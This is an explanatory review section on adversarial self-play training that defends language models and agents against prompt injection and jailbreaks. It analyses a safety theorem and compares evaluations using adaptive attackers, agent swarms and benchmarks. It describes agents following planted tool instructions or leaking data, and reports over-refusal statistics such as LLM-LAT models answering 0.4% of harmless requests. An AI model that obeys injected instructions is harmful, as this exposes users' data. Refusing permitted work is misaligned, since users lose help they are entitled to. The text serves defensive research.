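Real attackers can use strategies that an agent never faced in training, however many generators the developers included. The safety theorem of Liu and colleagues, introduced in the first section, seems to remove this worry, because at a Nash equilibrium the model answers every prompt safely, including prompts that were not in its training.

### The theorem, step by step

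In the theorem's game, a generator writes a prompt and a chat model answers it. A judge gives a reward of −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. A flat refusal counts as safe, so its reward is at least 0. The model tries to raise its average reward, and the generator tries to lower it.

The proof starts by supposing that the theorem is false:

1. The generator and the model are at equilibrium, but the model answers some prompt p unsafely, for a reward of −1.
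2. A generator that sent only p would hold the model to −1. The equilibrium generator is already a best response, so it must do at least as well, and the model's average against it is −1.
3. A model that refused everything would earn at least 0 against the same generator.
4. The model could therefore gain by switching to refusal, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The proof assumes the model gives one fixed answer to each prompt. But language models sample their answers, so the reward on a prompt is an average. Suppose the generator always sends a prompt where the model can do no better than refuse, for a reward of 0. On a second prompt, the model gives a safe, helpful answer worth 1 in 60% of samples and an unsafe answer worth −1 in the other 40%. The average reward there is 0.2, so the generator would gain nothing by switching to it. The model never receives the second prompt,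 so changing its answers to it would not raise its reward. The two are therefore at equilibrium, even though anyone who typed the second prompt would get an unsafe answer 40% of the time.

*MAGIC*, the loop for chat models mentioned earlier, closes this gap by using a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is stricter because the model must give a best response to every possible prompt, including those the generator never sends. If the model had any chance of answering a prompt unsafely, it could raise its average reward by refusing instead, so unsafe answers must have zero probability on every prompt.

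This stronger result relies on a stronger assumption, that the model responds optimally to every prompt. The proof uses only this assumption, not the generator. Training can't enforce it directly, because the model gets no reward on prompts it never receives. Its safety on those prompts depends on how well it generalizes. A language model also gives every possible answer some tiny probability, unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens.

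### Where the assumptions fail

Step 2 needs a generator that can write any prompt. Liu and colleagues reward their generator for preserving the intent of the request it rewrites, and note that the guarantee then covers only generators constrained in this way. Generators for tool-using agents are often more tightly constrained. If a generator may edit only one tool response, even an exact equilibrium gives no guarantee against an attacker who controls two.

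Step 3 requires a safe option that never earns less than 0. In practice, Liu and colleagues penalize their model for refusing harmless requests, so they restrict the game to models that do not refuse such requests. This restriction excludes the model in step 3, which refuses everything. The argument still works if some permitted model is safe on every prompt, but this is an extra assumption. *MAGIC* instead assumes that every prompt has a safe response worth at least 0.

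ARLAS, Google's system for web agents, does not meet this condition. Its agent gets the same reward, −1, for a leak as for a failed task. The agent therefore loses nothing by leaking on a task it can't finish, so neither theorem guarantees that the user is protected.

Both theorems also assume the judge's verdict is correct. To check whether their model had merely learned to fool WildGuard, the judge they used in training, Liu and colleagues trained another version with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. It did better on 8 of 11 safety measures. If the original gains had come from fooling WildGuard, the switch should have lowered WildGuard's scores. This is good evidence that the gains didn't come from errors peculiar to one judge, but both judges could still miss the same kinds of harm.

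The theorems describe an exact equilibrium, which *MAGIC* calls generally intractable for large language models. An approximate equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee. If each side could still gain up to 0.05 by switching strategy, the model's average reward against the current generator is at least −0.05, because refusing would earn 0. A different prompt could lower the average by another 0.05, to −0.1. If the model's safe answers are all refusals worth 0, it could give unsafe answers to that prompt in 10% of samples. An attacker who sent the prompt 50 times would almost certainly get one.

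### Tests against the training opponent and its relatives

Nobody can show that a language model has reached an equilibrium, so its safety has to be tested. The generator from training is the least demanding opponent, and even its attacks can often succeed. In cross-play, the final *AgentSafeEvo* generator succeeded against the final agent about half the time.

Wang and colleagues, who developed ARLAS, used a broader set of opponents on web tasks that their agents had not seen. They ran the final agent from each of several training methods against the final generator from each method. The ARLAS agent leaked information least often against every generator. An agent trained only to complete tasks did as badly as the original model.

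The ARLAS generator was also the most effective attacker. The ARLAS agent had an advantage over the rival agents here because only it had trained against earlier versions of this generator. Its results against the rivals' generators, which it had not trained against, are better evidence of how it handles new attackers. However, the ARLAS developers ran the whole comparison themselves, and none of the rival generators had trained against the finished ARLAS agent.

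OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, the generator that wrote some of the attacks used in GPT-5.6's training. The scenarios came from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025 and were not used in training. As in training, GPT-Red could test drafts of its attacks first. Wallace and colleagues report that fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded, and that the rate had fallen steadily since GPT-5.3. They ran the models without the extra protections in OpenAI's products, so attacks on those products should succeed less often.

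This figure is an average over attempts, but a persistent attacker needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about a third of the time. Real attempts on the same scenario are not independent, and GPT-5.6 may resist every attack in many scenarios, so the average alone does not show how many scenarios a persistent attacker could eventually break.

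In OpenAI's controlled comparison, mentioned earlier, agents trained against a learning generator were more robust than agents trained against frozen ones. Wallace and colleagues measured robustness by averaging results on tests of direct prompt injection, where the attack comes in a chat message. Five of the six test sets contain attacks from OpenAI's own generators, most of them trained in similar ways, which may favour the agent trained against a learning generator. The sixth, TensorTrust, contains attacks that people wrote in an online game.

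### Fixed benchmarks

Benchmarks written by other researchers avoid this resemblance, although their attacks usually cannot adapt to the agent. Wang and colleagues tested their *AgentSafeEvo* agent on four of them, comparing it with the original 8-billion-parameter model and with an agent trained against a frozen generator. Lower scores are better, and the last column shows the frozen-generator agent's improvement as a share of the full improvement.

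| Benchmark | Original agent | Frozen generator | Full method | Share achieved with a frozen generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.11% | 31.01% | 17.84% | 58% |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.37 | 30.00 | 6.53 | 46% |
| MSB, attack success | 60.43% | 38.64% | 31.25% | 75% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 22.20% | 6.71% | 6.18% | 97% |

The full method greatly improved results on Agent-SafetyBench and AgentHarm. On AgentDojo, the extra improvement was half a percentage point, barely more than the frozen-generator agent's standard deviation of 0.43 points over three runs. The full method also includes the scenario weighting described earlier, so the improvements cannot all be attributed to the learning generator.

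AgentDojo may be too easy to show a difference between the two agents. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, say that the fixed attacks in such benchmarks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. The full method helped most on AgentHarm, but that benchmark measures whether an agent refuses harmful tasks, which is a different skill from ignoring a planted instruction.

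The ARLAS team also used AgentDojo, after training only on web tasks.

| Agent | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, original | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained only to complete tasks | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3 14B, original | 1.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, ARLAS | 1.4% | 31.2% |

ARLAS helped both models only slightly. The agent trained only to complete tasks became easier to attack and finished fewer AgentDojo tasks, so training on the web tasks alone did not transfer to AgentDojo.

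The two teams' results are not comparable. In the ARLAS tests, 1.6% of attacks succeeded against the original Qwen3 14B, while in the *AgentSafeEvo* tests, 22.2% succeeded against the smaller original Qwen3 8B. Model size alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large, so the teams may have used different attacks or settings.

### Unfamiliar domains and human attackers

GPT-5.6's adversarial training excluded one dataset from each broad area, such as web search or function calling, and all agentic coding tasks, in which the agent works with files and software tools. OpenAI also held out the more effective half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks. The table shows results on these held-out tasks and attacks alongside others from OpenAI's tests.

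| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who or what wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved attacks, held-out datasets and agentic coding | OpenAI's generators | Resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| Chat attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | A generator that specialized in them | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Original attacks from the 2025 contest | People | Resisted all of them |

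The model did worst on the held-out sets, partly because OpenAI had chosen attacks that were already known to work. Wallace and colleagues also warn that errors in labels and scoring keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests. Even so, a model that resists almost every new attack in one set of scenarios can fail against many selected attacks in another. Because the sets differ in both attacks and tasks, we can't tell which of the two caused the failures.

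GPT-5.6's perfect score against human attacks comes from a test that replays old attacks, which contestants wrote for other models and could not adapt to GPT-5.6. Kurakin and colleagues report that replayed attacks from the same contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The test can still reveal a badly protected model, but it no longer shows which of the best models is safer.

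GPT-Red also found more working attacks than the contestants when Wallace and colleagues gave it the contestants' scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The researchers caution that people may still think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

Human attackers are more dangerous when they can respond to the defence they face. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports an online contest with more than 500 participants. They produced 265 successful attacks against a defence that marks which text to trust, and 178 against one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Across the whole contest, participants succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. Neither of these two defences changes the model's weights, so the results do not directly measure adversarial training, but they show how misleading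 a fixed test can be.

### Attackers that adapt to the finished agent

The most demanding test is to freeze the agent and let a new attacker search for its weaknesses. In Go, such a test revealed weaknesses in a network that could beat nearly all the adversaries it had trained against.

Liu and colleagues tried three existing attack methods that revise their prompts in response to the target. The methods were unrelated to the training generator, but the developers ran the tests themselves. The table gives attack success rates before and after self-play training.

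| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Training helped in every case, so the models learned to resist more than the generator they trained against. But X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, still succeeded at least 62% of the time. The training game consisted of one prompt and one answer, which may be why the defence carried over less well to longer conversations.

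Earlier studies found that defences trained on a fixed collection of attacks could fail against new ones. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on small tool-using agents. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on successful responses to known attacks reduced the attack success rate from 56% to 12%. New attacks designed with full access to the model and its defences succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight defences. Most real attackers do not have that access to a commercial model.

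Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. Three of the defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train a model on adversarial examples. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring.

These studies are strong evidence against relying on fixed attacks for training or testing, but weaker evidence against adversarial loops, which neither study tested. A loop might produce a stronger defence because its generator keeps changing, but its developers need to show this against attackers as determined as those in the studies.

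Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested much newer models in November 2026. They wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools for an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session. The attacker, a group of AI agents working together, tried to make the tested agent call an unrelated tool, such as one that records health measurements. An attack succeeded only if the agent called that tool with almost exactly the details the attacker intended. The attacker could test up to 320 attacks per scenario. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

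| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack from the weaker attackers, so a developer who tested it only against them might have thought it invulnerable. A stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios, and in 34% when given more tries. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, failed in 99% of scenarios at the full budget. Robustness figures mean little without the attacker's ability and the number of tries.

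The harmless goals probably make these rates higher than they would be for theft or sabotage. An agent that refuses to send passwords to strangers might still follow a web page's instruction to record a heart rate. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model ignores planted instructions rather than whether it recognizes danger. They also turned off protections outside the Gemini models.

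A smaller test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios kept those protections on and gave a weaker attacker only 25 tries. The attacker succeeded in six scenarios (7.5%) against Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had almost always failed in the main test. Too many conditions differed between the two tests to say how much the protections helped.

Kurakin and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6 or the agents from ARLAS and *AgentSafeEvo*. Gemini's 34% is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, while GPT-5.6's figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, so the two can't be compared directly. The most useful next test would put GPT-5.6 against a new attacker of this kind, with the same scenarios and number of tries as for Gemini. Running that test outside OpenAI, with an attacker unrelated to GPT-Red, would remove the two main doubts about the existing results.

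### What the added safety costs

Liu and colleagues compared their self-play method with LLM-LAT, another form of adversarial training, which makes a model almost perfectly safe but also makes it refuse far too many harmless requests. On a set of harmless requests that look harmful, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model originally answered 92.4%. It answered 0.4% after LLM-LAT and 94.8% after self-play.

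Self-play still made the models less likely to comply with harmless requests deliberately written to look suspicious. The same Llama model's compliance with these requests fell from 98.4% to 93.6%, and its win rate in a test of general instruction-following fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's compliance fell less, from 99.2% to 96.9%, and its win rate rose slightly. The models could reason privately before answering. Without this, Llama answered only 52.8% of the suspicious-looking requests.

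The *AgentSafeEvo* agent became more useful as well as safer. Under attack on AgentDojo, it finished 66.5% of its tasks, compared with 53.6% for the original model and 61.4% for the agent trained against a frozen generator. A commercial-style filter that removes suspicious tool outputs reduced attack success from 22.2% to 16.4%, but it also reduced task completion to 47.4%.

The agent's score on a test of choosing and calling functions hardly changed, from 66.1% before training to 66.0% after. On questions that require several dependent tool calls, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 39.4% with a frozen generator and to 48.0% with the full method. These scores don't isolate over-refusal, because none comes from harmless tasks made to look dangerous.

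Wallace and colleagues say they set out to measure over-refusal in GPT-5.6, but they give no figure for it. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how their eight defences affect normal use.
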